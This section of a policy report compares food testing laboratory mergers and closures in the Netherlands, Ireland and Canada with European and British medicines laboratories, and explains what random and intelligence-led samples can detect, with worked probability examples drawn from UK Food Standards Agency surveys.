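### The steps to a single Dutch laboratory

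In 2007 the Dutch agriculture and health ministers asked officials to review the efficiency of three public bodies that tested food: the food inspection authority (now the NVWA), the national public health institute (RIVM), and RIKILT, a food safety institute at Wageningen University & Research. Two years later, in *Vragen van het lid Van Velzen (SP)*, the opposition MP Van Velzen (2009) asked the ministers why they were privatising part of this work.

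The ministers replied that chemistry would go to RIKILT, and microbiology and risk assessment to RIVM, so that each kind of work went to the institute strongest in it. They denied that this exchange was meant to save money. But they were also studying whether to combine the inspection authority's laboratories with RIKILT, and that plan contributed to the authority's savings target, as did moving its food laboratories to one site and possibly contracting out routine tests.

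The decision to merge the authority's laboratory with RIKILT came in June 2018. In its *Brief van de Minister van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit* (2018), the Dutch agriculture ministry told parliament that the authority's laboratory was too small to make the best use of new methods and had too little capacity to respond flexibly to incidents and crises. RIKILT was better at developing methods, and the two laboratories already shared a building in Wageningen.

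The ministry planned to complete the merger on 1 January 2019. Talks with trade unions and works councils took longer than expected, and in October 2018 a second *Brief van de Minister van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit* (2018) postponed it to the first half of 2019. The new institute, Wageningen Food Safety Research (WFSR), opened on 1 June 2019. Sikkema's *Merged Rikilt and NVWA lab get new name* reports that 130 people from the authority's laboratory joined more than 220 at RIKILT. The ministry had put the number from the authority's laboratory at 116.

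The two laboratories took longer to work as one. *Evaluatie van de Wettelijke Onderzoekstaken Voedselveiligheid Beleid (WOT-VV Beleid)* (Bongers, Hermanussen and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation for the agriculture ministry, found that they still had separate computer systems for managing samples and different working cultures. In January 2021 the government moved further testing work into the programme that WFSR carries out for the inspection authority, so that the authority could direct that work.

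### How long it took and what it cost

When the FSA rejected a central laboratory for England and Wales, it said the Dutch had taken 14 years to centralise theirs, but gave no start or end date. The Dutch merger took effect about 12 years after the 2007 review. The agency may have been counting from that review to the transfer of work in January 2021, a period of between 13 and 14 years.

Most of that time passed before the ministry decided to merge the laboratories, and carrying out the merger then took only a year. The Dutch laboratories already shared a building and worked mainly for central government, so England and Wales, where the laboratories have separate owners, could not count on merging theirs as quickly.

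The cost of centralising is harder to establish. The FSA reported that the Dutch had invested significantly in the central facility but did not say how much. In 2018 the agriculture ministry promised that the authority's testing at the merged laboratory would stay within its existing budget of €16.9 million a year. That figure excludes whatever the government had already spent on merging the laboratories.

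Spending on the inspection authority's testing later rose, according to *Evaluatie WOT-VV Handhaving* (Oostdijk, de Vries and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of the programme for the authority. The programme's budget was €16.2 million in 2020, €23.6 million in 2021 and €26.8 million in 2023, including VAT. Most of the first increase probably came from work the government transferred in January 2021. The later increase of about 14 per cent came after that transfer, but some of it will reflect higher prices. WFSR also overspent its budget by 2 to 6 per cent each year from 2020 to 2022.

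These figures show that the Dutch government kept paying for a large public laboratory, but not whether the merger saved money, since nobody knows what two separate laboratories would have cost by 2023. The FSA's support for the laboratories in England and Wales was much smaller, at £2.1 million a year, although the Dutch budget also covers microbiology.

### What the merged institute does

WFSR tests samples for the inspection authority, interprets the results and supports the authority when it fines a business or goes to court. It also develops methods, advises ministers and organises proficiency tests for other laboratories. By 2020 it was the national reference laboratory in 13 fields and the European Union's reference laboratory in two. In a chemical food safety crisis, it must be available around the clock, according to *Evaluatierapport WOT-Voedselveiligheid Beleid* (2026), a letter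 to parliament from the renamed agriculture ministry, the Ministerie van Landbouw, Visserij, Voedselzekerheid en Natuur.

Some of the institute's work has moved out of the laboratory. In *Wageningen Food Safety Research* (2021), an interview with Wageningen University & Research, the institute's director, Robert van Gorcom, described handheld scanners that could check whether an unopened bottle contains real olive oil. Inspectors can then take more measurements on the spot and send only suspect samples to Wageningen. He expected this to lead to less routine testing and more detective work.

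Before the merger, RIKILT also did some tests for food companies. It had to give these up because the government did not want the laboratory's independence questioned in court. WFSR may still join research projects that involve companies if the inspection authority and the ministries approve.

The restriction protects WFSR's independence, but unlike the British laboratories, the institute cannot look for private customers when public work declines. Its managers told Oostdijk and colleagues that they had no financial reserves, and that staff found it demotivating when the authority or ministries turned down their research proposals. Bongers and colleagues had already warned that the institute would depend more heavily on political decisions and might lose touch with the food industry.

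From 2019 to 2023, WFSR received permission to do testing for outside customers 21 of the 22 times it asked, and for 158 of 168 research projects. These approval rates are a poor measure of how much work the institute gave up under the restriction, because staff often did not apply when they expected a refusal.

Oostdijk and colleagues judged that WFSR was doing its job well but would come under pressure in the medium term. They suggested either paying more to maintain its expertise or letting it earn more from outside work under new safeguards. In June 2026 the agriculture minister decided to keep the independence rules for the institute's policy work. Unless the government relaxes those rules for the inspection authority's programme, public money will be the main way to relieve the pressure.

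### Did the Dutch merger keep the country's capability?

The range of tests appears to have held up. An independent review committee reported that pesticides and food viruses had recently been added to the institute's national reference work (Paul, Elliott and colleagues, 2021, *Assessment Report Wageningen Food Safety Research*). The institute's two European roles, for growth-promoting hormones and for toxins from moulds and plants, are weaker evidence of this, because RIKILT had been given the toxin role in 2018 and was due to take over hormone work from RIVM under the 2009 plan.

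Microbiology is a possible weak point. In 2009 ministers planned to concentrate it at RIVM, but the merger moved the inspection authority's microbiology to WFSR, while RIVM kept much of the reference work. Paul and colleagues found that WFSR received money for microbiological testing for the authority, but none for microbiology from the government's fund for longer-term research. Its spending on microbiology was due to fall from €8.2 million in 2021 to €7.9 million in 2023, while the programme as a whole grew.

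The merger gave the institute more staff than either laboratory had before. Paul and colleagues agreed that this had strengthened it, but they also found that critical expertise sometimes rested with one person and that suitable recruits were hard to find. They recommended checking every post and instrument for such weaknesses. Even a national institute with more than 300 employees can evidently depend too heavily on one person, as a British laboratory with a single public analyst does.

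Users complained most about turnaround time. Import inspectors told Oostdijk and colleagues that WFSR was often slow and that importers complained to them about it. The inspectors thought commercial laboratories were faster. WFSR replied that those laboratories might not follow the same rules, for example on how much of a sample to analyse, and that the authority sent it small batches at irregular intervals. It said it could work faster with a larger and steadier supply.

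The records are too limited to resolve the dispute. In 2022 the authority registered 18 reports of problems with WFSR's work, nine of them about turnaround, and passed on four as formal complaints. The annual reports for earlier years gave no number. Oostdijk and colleagues found no delays serious enough to harm the authority's core work, but they received little factual information on timing and did not examine the merger.

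Surge capacity was one of the main reasons for the merger, and several people told the 2021 review committee that WFSR responded well to emergencies. These were opinions rather than measurements, and the committee was not entirely independent, because Wageningen's executive board had commissioned the review and the chair, Harry Paul, had once led the inspection authority. In 2024 Oostdijk and colleagues recommended that the authority, the institute and the health ministry check whether they agreed on what support WFSR should provide in a crisis. It is surprising that this still needed checking five years after the merger.

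Paul and colleagues left the institute's performance after the merger to the next review, because their assessment formally covered only 2016 to 2019. A later evaluation, *Evaluatie Wettelijke Onderzoekstaken Voedselveiligheid Beleid* (Bongers, Smeitink and colleagues, 2026), covers the institute's policy work from 2021 to 2025, well after the merger. According to the minister's letter, it found that work effective and efficient. This is good evidence that WFSR serves ministers well, but the finding does not compare the institute with the two laboratories it replaced.

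### Ireland's division of specialisms

Ireland shares specialist work among several laboratories. According to Food Standards Scotland, each does some routine testing and has its own specialist techniques. The agency offered this arrangement as a model for Scotland in 2022, saying it was proven to improve efficiency and strengthen capability, but gave no figures for tests, costs or turnaround times.

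In principle, the division has an advantage over a single laboratory. Every laboratory keeps some routine work, so several can help when an incident requires large numbers of common tests. But if only one laboratory can do a specialist test, the country depends on it as much as it would on a national institute.

This arrangement also needs somebody to assign the specialisms and pay for them, which Scotland has yet to settle.

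### Canada's plan to close its allergen laboratory

The Canadian Food Inspection Agency has a laboratory in Longueuil, Quebec, that tests food for allergens and checks whether nutrition labels are accurate. At the end of January 2026, the agency told all 17 employees there by letter that it no longer needed their positions. The closure was part of a government spending review, and the 2025 federal budget had set out a plan to cut the public service by 10 per cent by the end of 2028-29.

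The laboratory was due to stop work at the end of April 2026. But the agency withdrew the letters and postponed the closure to 2028, as Narcity reported that month in *Feds delay plan to shutter Quebec food allergy lab*. Employees would keep their current roles while the agency planned the transition. Their union, the Agriculture Union, welcomed the delay but pointed out that it did not guarantee anyone's job until 2028.

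The union and the agency disagree about what Canada will lose. According to the union, Longueuil is the agency's only laboratory with the advanced technology needed to verify nutrition labels and detect allergens. It also tests shellfish for marine toxins. The union's president, Milton Dyck, argued that closing it would remove an essential protection for more than three million Canadians with food allergies. The agency answered that allergen testing and other critical work would continue at its other laboratories.

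Both accounts could be accurate, because the union was describing what the other laboratories can do now and the agency what they should be able to do by 2028. Neither is a neutral source, since the union is defending jobs and the agency has to cut its budget. Comparing the laboratories' current accreditation schedules with those in force just before the closure could settle the disagreement.

In May 2026 the House of Commons agriculture committee recommended that the agency reconsider. The committee noted that Longueuil is the national reference and research centre for food allergens, and that the agency verifies nutrition labels there. The government rejected the recommendation in September, according to CityNews' *Federal government defends closure of seven research facilities* (2026). It confirmed that laboratory work at Longueuil would end and gave 2028-29 as the planned year. Other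 agency laboratories would take over essential functions, with support from accredited outside laboratories "where appropriate".

The mention of outside laboratories matters because in April the agency had spoken only of its own network. Buying tests from a company can keep them available, as it has for many councils in England. But a company that sells allergen tests has less reason to maintain a national reference centre. The future of reference work and research may depend on whether the government counts them among the "essential" functions it has promised to continue.

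The two-year delay helps only if the specialists stay. The same government reply confirmed the closure of seven agricultural research centres and farms, which do farming research rather than check food for sale as Longueuil does. The Agriculture Union reported that nearly all their scientists and technicians had already left, although the government had not set closure dates and much of the equipment was still there. Staff at Longueuil, who know that their laboratory is due to close, could also leave early. If they leave in 2027, the agency may have nobody to train the people who take over their tests.

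The union also argued that Canada needs the laboratory more because of cuts in the United States. It claimed that the Trump administration had "gutted" the Food and Drug Administration, which oversees most American food, and so put the quality of imports in doubt. The union named no laboratory or test and gave no staff numbers, so its claim doesn't show which American testing programmes the government cut or whether it later restored any. If American checks did weaken, however, Canada would have more reason to test imports itself.

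### What the cases have in common

The table sets the evidence from the Netherlands and Canada against the four measures.

| Measure | Netherlands, merged in 2019 | Canada, closure planned for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on offer | Reference work expanded; microbiology has less secure funding | Agency promises to move essential tests; union says no other agency laboratory has the technology |
| Staff | More than 330 in one institute at the start; some expertise rests with one person | 17 at risk; their future roles are undecided |
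| Turnaround time | Complaints from importers; no reliable comparison with the period before 2019 | Depends on which laboratories take over |
| Surge capacity | Users praised the emergency response; no count of samples | Depends on spare capacity at those laboratories |

The Dutch case looks much more like a merger than a loss of capability. The government combined laboratories with different strengths and kept funding them, and the range of tests does not seem to have shrunk. The same is probably true of Ireland's division of work, though the evidence is one favourable sentence from a Scottish agency. Canada's plan began as a spending cut, and it will also reduce capability unless the agency moves the tests and the expertise before the laboratory closes.

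Three countries are too few to show which kind of change is more common, especially since one of the closures has not happened yet. They suggest, though, that funding after the change matters more than the number of laboratories. The Dutch government reduced two laboratories to one but then funded a large institute. In England and Wales, nobody was responsible for moving a closed laboratory's rarer tests or its staff elsewhere.

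The largest gap in the evidence is in turnaround time and surge capacity, which the Dutch evaluations cover mostly through interviews. It is probably too late to reconstruct good Dutch figures for the years before 2019, but Canada still has time to collect its own. If the Canadian inspection agency published Longueuil's accredited tests, reporting times and maximum weekly number of samples before 2028, anyone could check a few years later whether its other laboratories had matched them.

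## Official medicines laboratories and their budgets

European medicines laboratories as a group have not declined, unlike British food laboratories. Their network has gained members since 2018, and in 2023 its laboratories tested more medicines than in 2015 and checked about as many batches of vaccines and blood products. The British regulator planned large job cuts in 2021 and the French regulator gave up a laboratory site, but both countries still have official laboratories. Staffing figures are too scarce to rule out a decline in particular countries.

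This conclusion applies only to Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration runs its own drug testing on a separate budget, and European figures cannot show how its 2025 staff cuts affected that testing.

### Members and tests in the European network

The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), part of the Council of Europe, has co-ordinated the network since 1995. Miquel (2025), in *Fight against the counterfeiting of medicinal products in the OMCL Network*, counted 68 member laboratories in 42 countries in March 2025, one more laboratory and one more country than EDQM had reported in 2024. Egypt joined later in 2025, bringing the total to 69 laboratories, according to *EDQM*, a trade news item from GMP Publishing.

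Older reports give attendance at the annual meeting instead of membership. Manufacturing Chemist's *OMCL Network meets higher demand for independent experimental testing* reported that 61 laboratories attended in 2016. EDQM's *OMCL Network discusses strategy and reviews past year’s activity at annual meeting* (2019) also gave 61, though that figure may include regulators as well as laboratories. By comparison, the number of public analysts' laboratories in the UK fell from 20 to nine between 2010 and 2021.

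Membership could grow even if a laboratory closed, because a new member in one country can offset the loss of one in another, and a member can close a site without leaving the network. Malta was the only EU country outside the network in March 2025. Miquel gives no reason, and Malta may never have had a laboratory, so its absence is not evidence that it closed one and began buying tests abroad.

The network's largest shared testing programme covers medicines sold in several European countries under linked national approvals. *Manufacturing Chemist* reported that laboratories filed 996 test reports under it in 2015, and its figures imply about 810 in 2013. By 2023 laboratories were completing about 1,300 tests a year, according to EDQM's annual report, *Quality & use of medicines*. A smaller programme tests medicines that have a single approval for the whole EU. The European Medicines Agency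 (EMA) reported that 41 products were tested under it in 2012.

| Work of the network | Earlier year | 2023 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines with linked national approvals | 996 reports in 2015 | About 1,300 tests | Manufacturing Chemist; EDQM |
| Medicines with a single EU approval | 41 in 2012 | 44 planned, plus one active ingredient | EMA; EDQM |
| Batches of human vaccines and blood products | Nearly 12,000 in 2015 | About 11,900 | Manufacturing Chemist; EDQM |

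Most of the growth in the largest programme came before 2018. The two programmes together tested almost 1,300 medicines that year, so the larger one had probably already reached about 1,250. The network's database supports this. It grew from about 7,300 records at the end of 2015 to more than 17,800 at the end of 2023, an average of about 1,300 new records a year.

The number of batches has stayed about the same since 2015, when the UK was still a full partner in European batch release, so laboratories in the remaining countries have probably taken on some of the batches that the British laboratory used to check. EDQM reported more than 26,000 batch certificates for 2018, but that figure includes veterinary products, which the table leaves out, so it does not show a sudden peak.

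Staffing is the largest gap in these records. EDQM's report for 2023 does not give the total number of laboratory staff in the network, so it cannot show whether fewer scientists are now doing the same number of tests. It also gives no measure of surge capacity, although the laboratories must be able to respond to emergencies such as the 2018 contamination of valsartan, a blood pressure medicine.

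### Denmark has kept its staff but tests fewer products

The laboratory of Denmark's medicines regulator had 35 employees in 2012, according to the Danish Health and Medicines Authority's *Annual Report of activities concerning the OMCL-cooperation 2012*. In 2025 it had 34, equivalent to 32 full-time staff, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* (2026). The 2025 figure includes a team for general regulatory tasks, such as checking patient leaflets, so the number of people doing laboratory tests may have fallen slightly more.

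The number of products tested appears to have fallen much further. The laboratory tested 461 nationally authorised medicines in 2011, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual report 2011 on laboratory control activities* (2013), and 312 medicines and active ingredients in 2012. In 2025 it checked 271 items, made up of 229 finished medicines and 42 batches of active ingredients. But the three reports count products differently, and nearly four-fifths of the apparent fall came between 2011 and 2012. A change in counting or priorities would explain such a sudden drop better than a gradual loss of resources.

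The Danish Medicines Agency reported that analyses had become more complex and that staff ran more tests on each product than in previous years. The agency therefore prefers a weighted count, which gives extra weight to products that need more than three checks. This count was 486 in 2025, against a target of 350. The laboratory did more than planned, but the agency sets the target itself, so exceeding it is weak evidence that Denmark tests enough.

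One part of the workload does resemble the British food record. In 2012 the Danish laboratory screened 57 products that might contain undeclared medicines, most of them from customs officers. In 2025 it tested six, along with 24 sleep supplements in a joint project with the food authority. It reported that it had been receiving considerably fewer suspect products in recent years. The laboratory depends on others to find these products and send them in. Unlike a public analyst's laboratory, however, it had plenty of other work, which its own agency had planned.

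The laboratory's capability has shrunk in one area and grown in others. The accreditation described in 2012 covered radioactive medicines, but the 2025 report lists only biological, biochemical and chemical testing. In 2012 the laboratory planned to buy a more accurate mass spectrometer to identify unknown compounds, and by 2025 it was using high-resolution mass spectrometers for most suspect samples. It had also developed a test for semaglutide (a diabetes and weight-loss drug) and related substances, and used it to identify the contents of two products.

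The 2025 report has only "Nothing to report" under "Difficulties encountered". The staff numbers support that answer, though a regulator has some reason to present its own laboratory favourably. Public analysts, by contrast, described shortages of scientists and missing tests in the same period.

### France moved from three laboratory sites to two

In 2017, the French medicines regulator, ANSM, ran its laboratory directorate from three sites: Saint-Denis (near Paris), Lyon and Montpellier (ANSM, 2017). *Décision DG n° 2025-19 du 18/04/2025* lists only Lyon and Montpellier (ANSM, 2025).

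The change came from a plan for a shared building in Lyon, which ANSM and Anses, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health, launched in February 2021 (ANSM, 2021). According to an interview published by Anses, the two agencies' laboratories in Lyon were close together in ageing premises, and both needed more room. ANSM's vaccine specialists already worked in Lyon, and the agencies used the project to bring in the team from Saint-Denis that checked batches of medicines made from blood.

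This looks more like a merger than a loss. The regulator invested in a new building and combined two teams with related work, much as the Dutch government did with its food laboratories. But Saint-Denis is about 400 kilometres from Lyon, and specialists who won't move are as hard to replace after a merger as after a closure. The number of people who moved with the blood products team would be the best evidence of whether France kept its expertise.

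Test totals would be less useful, because ANSM sets its testing programmes to fit the methods, equipment and staff it has, though it can use outside partners when it lacks a technique. This is sensible planning, but a laboratory could lose a tenth of its staff, plan a tenth fewer tests and still complete its whole programme. The programme also starts from an assessment of risks to patients, so a useful annual report would list the products ANSM wanted to test but could not.

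### The British laboratories since 2021

The UK divides its official medicines testing between a company and the regulator. LGC, the company that grew out of the Laboratory of the Government Chemist, has run the chemical laboratory under contract since 2001. The laboratory tests licensed, unlicensed and counterfeit medicines. It and the laboratory for the British Pharmacopoeia, the national collection of quality standards, together employ about 40 scientists. By October 2025, LGC had moved both laboratories to a new site in Guildford, where they share a building with the office of the Government Chemist (LGC, 2025).

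The contract gives this laboratory a more secure income than a public analyst's laboratory has, because the regulator agrees to pay for a service over several years. But LGC was the only bidder when it won the £25.8 million contract in March 2022, according to Find a Tender, the government's procurement website. If LGC left the market, the regulator might have no alternative at short notice. The Food Standards Agency has a similar problem in England and Wales, where one private supplier does most of the official food testing.

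The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) tests vaccines and blood products itself at the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC) in South Mimms, north of London. When the agency moved its offices to Canary Wharf in 2018, the institute's staff stayed in South Mimms, according to the MHRA's *Agency joining Government Hub*.

In 2021 the MHRA planned to cut 300 jobs, or 20 per cent of its workforce, according to Chemistry World's *MHRA to cut 300 jobs amid financial pressures arising from Brexit*. *'Sheer lunacy'*, published by the trade union Unite's Unite Live, put the workforce at 1,200, of which 20 per cent is 240. The agency did not reveal exactly where it would make the cuts, and neither figure shows how many laboratory posts were at risk.

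The union Unite linked the planned job cuts at the medicines regulator, the MHRA, to a severe loss of funding from the European regulatory system. In a letter reported in Civil Service World's *Medicines regulator MHRA to cut hundreds of jobs*, unions blamed ministers for failing to replace that money or make the agency's finances sustainable, and warned that the cuts could drive away skilled staff. The unions were defending their members' jobs, but their explanation of the shortfall is consistent with how the agency earns its money.

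Leaving the EU also gave the laboratory more work. Within the EU, one official laboratory tests and certifies a batch, and the other member states must accept the result. NIBSC left that arrangement on 1 January 2021 and became a stand-alone national laboratory for Great Britain. Citeline's *Brexit & COVID-19 Bring New Roles For UK Biological Medicines Control Lab* reported that it would do more batch testing as a result. The regulator planned to cut staff in the same year that its biological laboratory gained responsibilities and was checking the first Covid-19 vaccines.

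The institute is still a member of the wider European laboratory network and an observer in the part that handles batch release, according to NIBSC's *Batch release*. It can continue to exchange methods and compare its work with other laboratories, but as an observer it does not join the members in dividing up the batches.

Recent results do not suggest that the job cuts left the laboratory unable to keep up. According to MHRA performance figures, it took a median of three days to test a vaccine batch in the first quarter of 2026, against a target of 43. For blood products the median was five days against a target of 15, though the slowest batch took 22. In September 2026 the MHRA certified every batch on time.

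These figures are better evidence of whether the MHRA meets its deadlines than of how long the tests take. The agency starts counting only when it has received everything it needs, and some batches took zero days, so staff may be finishing much of the work on a sample while they wait for the manufacturer's documents. The MHRA still publishes a target, a median and the slowest result, which is more than anyone has published about turnaround times in official food testing.

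The MHRA planned to spend £36.8 million in 2023/24 on assessing and testing vaccines and blood products, including staff and overheads. The available figure covers only that year, so it cannot show a trend. The planned spending was about 17 times the £2.1 million a year that the Food Standards Agency had secured to support food laboratories. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because councils also pay for food tests and the MHRA's figure includes work outside the laboratory, but it still gives a rough idea of how much more money is available when the state tests every batch of a product before sale.

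### Why fees can make income steadier

In its annual report for 2020/21, the MHRA stated that fees funded all its regulation of medicines, according to *UK Regulator To Lose 20% Of Staff In Post-Brexit Cost-Cutting Plans* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. NIBSC, the agency's biological laboratory, earned about half its revenue from service fees, sales of biological standards and research funding. The Department of Health and Social Care paid the rest from taxes.

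Fees for batch testing are steadier than council payments mainly because a manufacturer cannot save money by skipping the test. Suppose a laboratory has fixed costs of £1.5 million a year and spends another £500 on each batch. If it tests 1,000 batches a year, a fee of £2,000 per batch covers its costs exactly. If production then falls by a tenth, the laboratory earns £1.8 million but spends £1.95 million, a gap it can close by raising the fee to about £2,170. Manufacturers cannot sell a batch without a certificate, so the higher fee does not reduce the number of tests.

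A council, by contrast, can respond to a higher price by sending fewer samples. The legal duty to test therefore protects the laboratory as much as the fee does. A levy on food companies would raise money, but without a required minimum number of tests it would not guarantee a laboratory any work.

The European figures are consistent with this explanation. The number of vaccine and blood product batches held steady, while the number of food samples, which public analysts depend on, fell by nearly two-thirds in the 2010s. The amount of work on a single product can still change abruptly. According to EDQM, European laboratories released more than 1,700 lots of Covid-19 vaccine in 2022 and about 320 in 2023. But other vaccines and blood products made up most of the batches, so the network still had plenty of work.

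Routine checks on ordinary medicines have less protection, because the regulator pays for them from its general budget and could cut them if licence fees fell. The EU shares the cost of the network's joint activities, which reduces this risk for its members.

The British job cuts show the limits of fee funding. The MHRA lost income because the UK had left a regulatory system, but British patients needed as many checks as before. The agency was already working on a new fee structure in 2021, and in 2026 it was preparing another consultation on its fees. Fees protect a laboratory from a council's budget problems but expose it to changes in trade and licensing that have little to do with the risk from medicines.

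### Whether fees make laboratories dependent on companies

A laboratory that earns money from the companies whose products it tests has a reason to keep them satisfied. That incentive is strongest when a manufacturer can choose among several laboratories, because a slow or strict one might lose work to another. European batch release creates some of the conditions for this because one certificate is valid throughout the EU. In *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use*, Milne (2025) recommended giving manufacturers the contact details of suitable laboratories and using at least two for each product. A second laboratory allows testing to continue if the first has to stop, but it may also let the manufacturer choose between them.

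Laboratories also depend on manufacturers for technical help. According to Milne, a manufacturer may supply its written methods, essential reagents and a forecast of how many batches it will make. When an official laboratory adopts a method that the company has validated, it checks that the method works when its own staff use it, but does not repeat the whole validation. This avoids duplicated work and unnecessary animal tests. However, if the method has a weakness, the company and the official laboratory could both miss the same problem.

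Repeating a company's test method can expose a weakness in it. The Danish Medicines Agency described a 2025 case in which a method required staff to dissolve a reference substance in a set amount of solvent. The Danish scientists found that the substance would not dissolve completely. The manufacturer's laboratory had already doubled the solvent without asking the regulator to approve the change, and the approved validation data came from the original, faulty version. The medicine met its specification, but the test used to establish this needed to be revalidated.

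The Danish laboratory also found faults in 61.8 per cent of its checks in 2025, mostly in labels and company documents. None of the failures came from a laboratory analysis. A laboratory eager to please manufacturers would be unlikely to raise so many objections. But label wording is usually cheap to correct, so these findings do not show how a laboratory would behave if a bad result meant destroying an expensive batch of vaccine.

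As one safeguard, members of the European network audit each other, and they carried out 15 full reassessments in 2023, according to EDQM. The auditors check that a laboratory meets the quality standards for its work. They would find it harder to detect the effects of subtle pressure from a manufacturer, such as a laboratory repeating a borderline test until it passed, unless the laboratory had recorded every attempt.

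## Whether industry tests and better-aimed samples can replace public testing

Councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland took 64 per cent fewer chemical, compositional and authenticity samples in 2019 than in 2013/14. Shoppers' protection may have fallen by less, because food companies do a lot of testing themselves and regulators now choose many of their samples more carefully. Well-aimed samples can find a suspected problem with far fewer tests, but they reveal little about food that nobody suspects. Company tests are unlikely to fill that gap, since each company decides what to test and has limited reasons to share the results.

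### The case that the lost samples matter little

Nobody can say how many samples would be enough. A Food Standards Agency (FSA) review found that other countries' approaches to sampling food vary widely, so there is no obvious international standard that Britain has fallen below. There is also no good reason to treat the 2013/14 total as the right one, because national funding for sampling peaked that year.

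Many of the samples that councils no longer take may also have been poor value. A council learns little by testing the same reliable brand of mince every year. Its officers are more likely to find a problem if they spend the money on a product that other countries have reported, or on one that has suddenly become popular.

Pistachio-filled Dubai-style chocolate was one such product. The Food Standards Agency bought 45 samples for its 2025/26 retail survey, and only one passed every test and label check. Eighteen contained undeclared peanut or sesame, and eight had mould toxins above the legal limits. The agency warned consumers before Christmas 2025. A random survey of a thousand foods might have included at most two of these bars.

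Food companies also test on a much larger scale than councils. The Food Industry Intelligence Network, through which companies share information about food fraud, carries out more than 50,000 authenticity tests a year, according to the Food Standards Agency. That is nearly five times the 10,398 non-microbiological samples that councils took in 2019, although one sample can need several tests. A manufacturer can test a spice and reject the delivery the same day, before it goes into thousands of ready meals, whereas a council officer who buys one of those meals from a shop may not get the result until customers have eaten the rest.

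On this view, public laboratories need to test only enough samples to investigate good leads and support prosecutions. Whether that is right depends partly on how much laboratories can detect with a given number of samples.

### What a random sample can detect

If a share *p* of the products on sale is bad, *n* products picked independently at random will all be good with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one bad product is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1 per cent of products are bad, 100 samples give a 63 per cent chance of finding one and 300 samples give about 95 per cent.

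| Random samples | 10% of products bad | 1% bad | 0.1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Taking fewer samples mainly reduces the chance of finding rare problems. If a country cut its random samples from 1,000 to 360, its chance of finding a problem that affects 1 per cent of products would drop only from nearly 100 per cent to 97 per cent. For a problem that affects 0.1 per cent of products, the chance would drop from 63 to 30 per cent. A problem that rare can still be serious if, for example, it is an undeclared allergen in a food that millions of people eat.

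The formula also shows why targeting works. If intelligence identifies a group of products in which 20 per cent are bad, 14 random samples from that group give a 96 per cent chance of finding one. A regulator sampling the whole market, where 1 per cent of products are bad, would need more than 300 samples to have the same chance.

These figures assume that the test always detects the fault. If it detects only half of the bad products, 300 samples give a 78 per cent chance instead of 95. They also assume that the samples are independent, but contamination often affects whole batches, so 300 jars from one batch reveal much less about the market than 300 jars from different producers.

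A food survey can find no contamination even when a small share of the food is contaminated. Pierce reports that the FSA recently tested 313 whole lettuces and found no *Salmonella* and no Shiga toxin-producing *E. coli*. If 1 per cent of lettuces had carried *Salmonella*, a random sample of that size would have missed it about 4 per cent of the time, so the result is good evidence that the true figure was below 1 per cent. The FSA's conclusion that the risk is low is reasonable, but if one lettuce in 1,000 had carried *Salmonella*, the survey would still have found none 73 per cent of the time.

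### Why targeted results do not describe the market

Suppose shops sell 100,000 products and a regulator suspects 1,000 of them. If 30 per cent of the suspect products and 1 per cent of the other 99,000 are bad, there are 1,290 bad products, or about 1.3 per cent of all those on sale. The regulator suspects 300 of them and does not suspect the other 990.

If the regulator tests only suspect products, about 30 per cent of its samples will fail. Anyone who takes this as the market's failure rate will overestimate that rate more than twentyfold. The regulator will also miss the 990 bad products outside the suspect group, which make up more than three-quarters of all the bad products on the market.

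A low failure rate is just as hard to interpret. It may mean that food is generally sound, or that the regulator tested the wrong products because its intelligence was out of date. Statisticians can correct for uneven sampling when they know how likely each product was to be chosen, but nobody can assign that probability to a product an official picked because of a tip-off.

The Food Standards Agency (FSA) accepts this limit. An agency director described the 2025/26 survey results as "not reflective of wider food safety and standards in the UK" in the press release *Major annual retail survey leads to action on Dubai-style chocolate, goat meat*. The FSA gave a similar warning about its 2023-24 survey, in which 87 per cent of samples were satisfactory.

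### What the surveys found

The FSA's surveys have all focused on likely problems, though some also included foods from a typical shopping basket. Food Safety Magazine reported the 2020 results. For the October 2022 survey, Food Safety News' *FSA survey assesses food product compliance* (2024) gives the number of samples, and Food Business Africa's *FSA survey reveals high compliance rates in UK food retail* gives the pass rate. The 2023-24 sample total comes from Henderson's *Targeted Surveillance of UK Retail Food Products Finds 87 Percent Compliant* (2024). The Scottish pass rates in the table come from adding up the results that Food Standards Scotland (FSS) published for each food group.

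| Survey | How officials chose the food | Samples | Satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSA, 2020 | Highest-risk products and businesses | 1,010 | 82% |
| FSA, October 2022 | Likely risks, with foods from a typical basket | 1,215 | 81% |
| FSA, 2023-24 | Likely risks, with foods from a typical basket | 1,025 | 87% |
| FSA, 2025/26 | Intelligence and market trends | 800 | 72% |
| FSS, 2023-24 | Emerging risks and council reports | 1,215 | About 92% |
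| FSS, 2024-25 | Emerging risks and council reports | 749 | About 97% |
| FSS shopping basket pilot | Commonly bought foods | 311 | No rate in the December 2025 account |

The pass rate for FSA samples fell from 87 per cent in 2023-24 to 72 per cent in 2025-26, but this is not good evidence that British food got worse, because three products account for much of the fall. Dubai-style chocolate, goat meat and supplements made from the herb ashwagandha made up 125 of the 800 samples in 2025-26 but 100 of the 228 failures. Without them, 81 per cent of the samples passed.

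The allergen results show the same effect more clearly. Food Safety News' *Sampling uncovers allergen and authenticity issues* reported that 4 per cent of the products tested for allergens in 2024 failed. In 2025/26 the failure rate tripled to 12 per cent, but Dubai-style chocolate accounted for 18 of the about 25 failures. About 4 per cent of the other foods failed, the same as in 2024.

The choice of shops also affects the overall pass rate. About 60 per cent of the 2025/26 samples came from small businesses, where 64 per cent passed, compared with 82 per cent at large ones. If small businesses had supplied only 16 per cent of the samples, with the same pass rate in each group, the overall rate would have been about 80 per cent. The gap between large and small sellers is hard to interpret, because the FSA looked for Dubai-style chocolate mainly in small shops, discount stores and online.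 In 2023/24, when the agency tested other foods, the gap was only four percentage points, with pass rates of 90 per cent at large sellers and 86 per cent at small ones.

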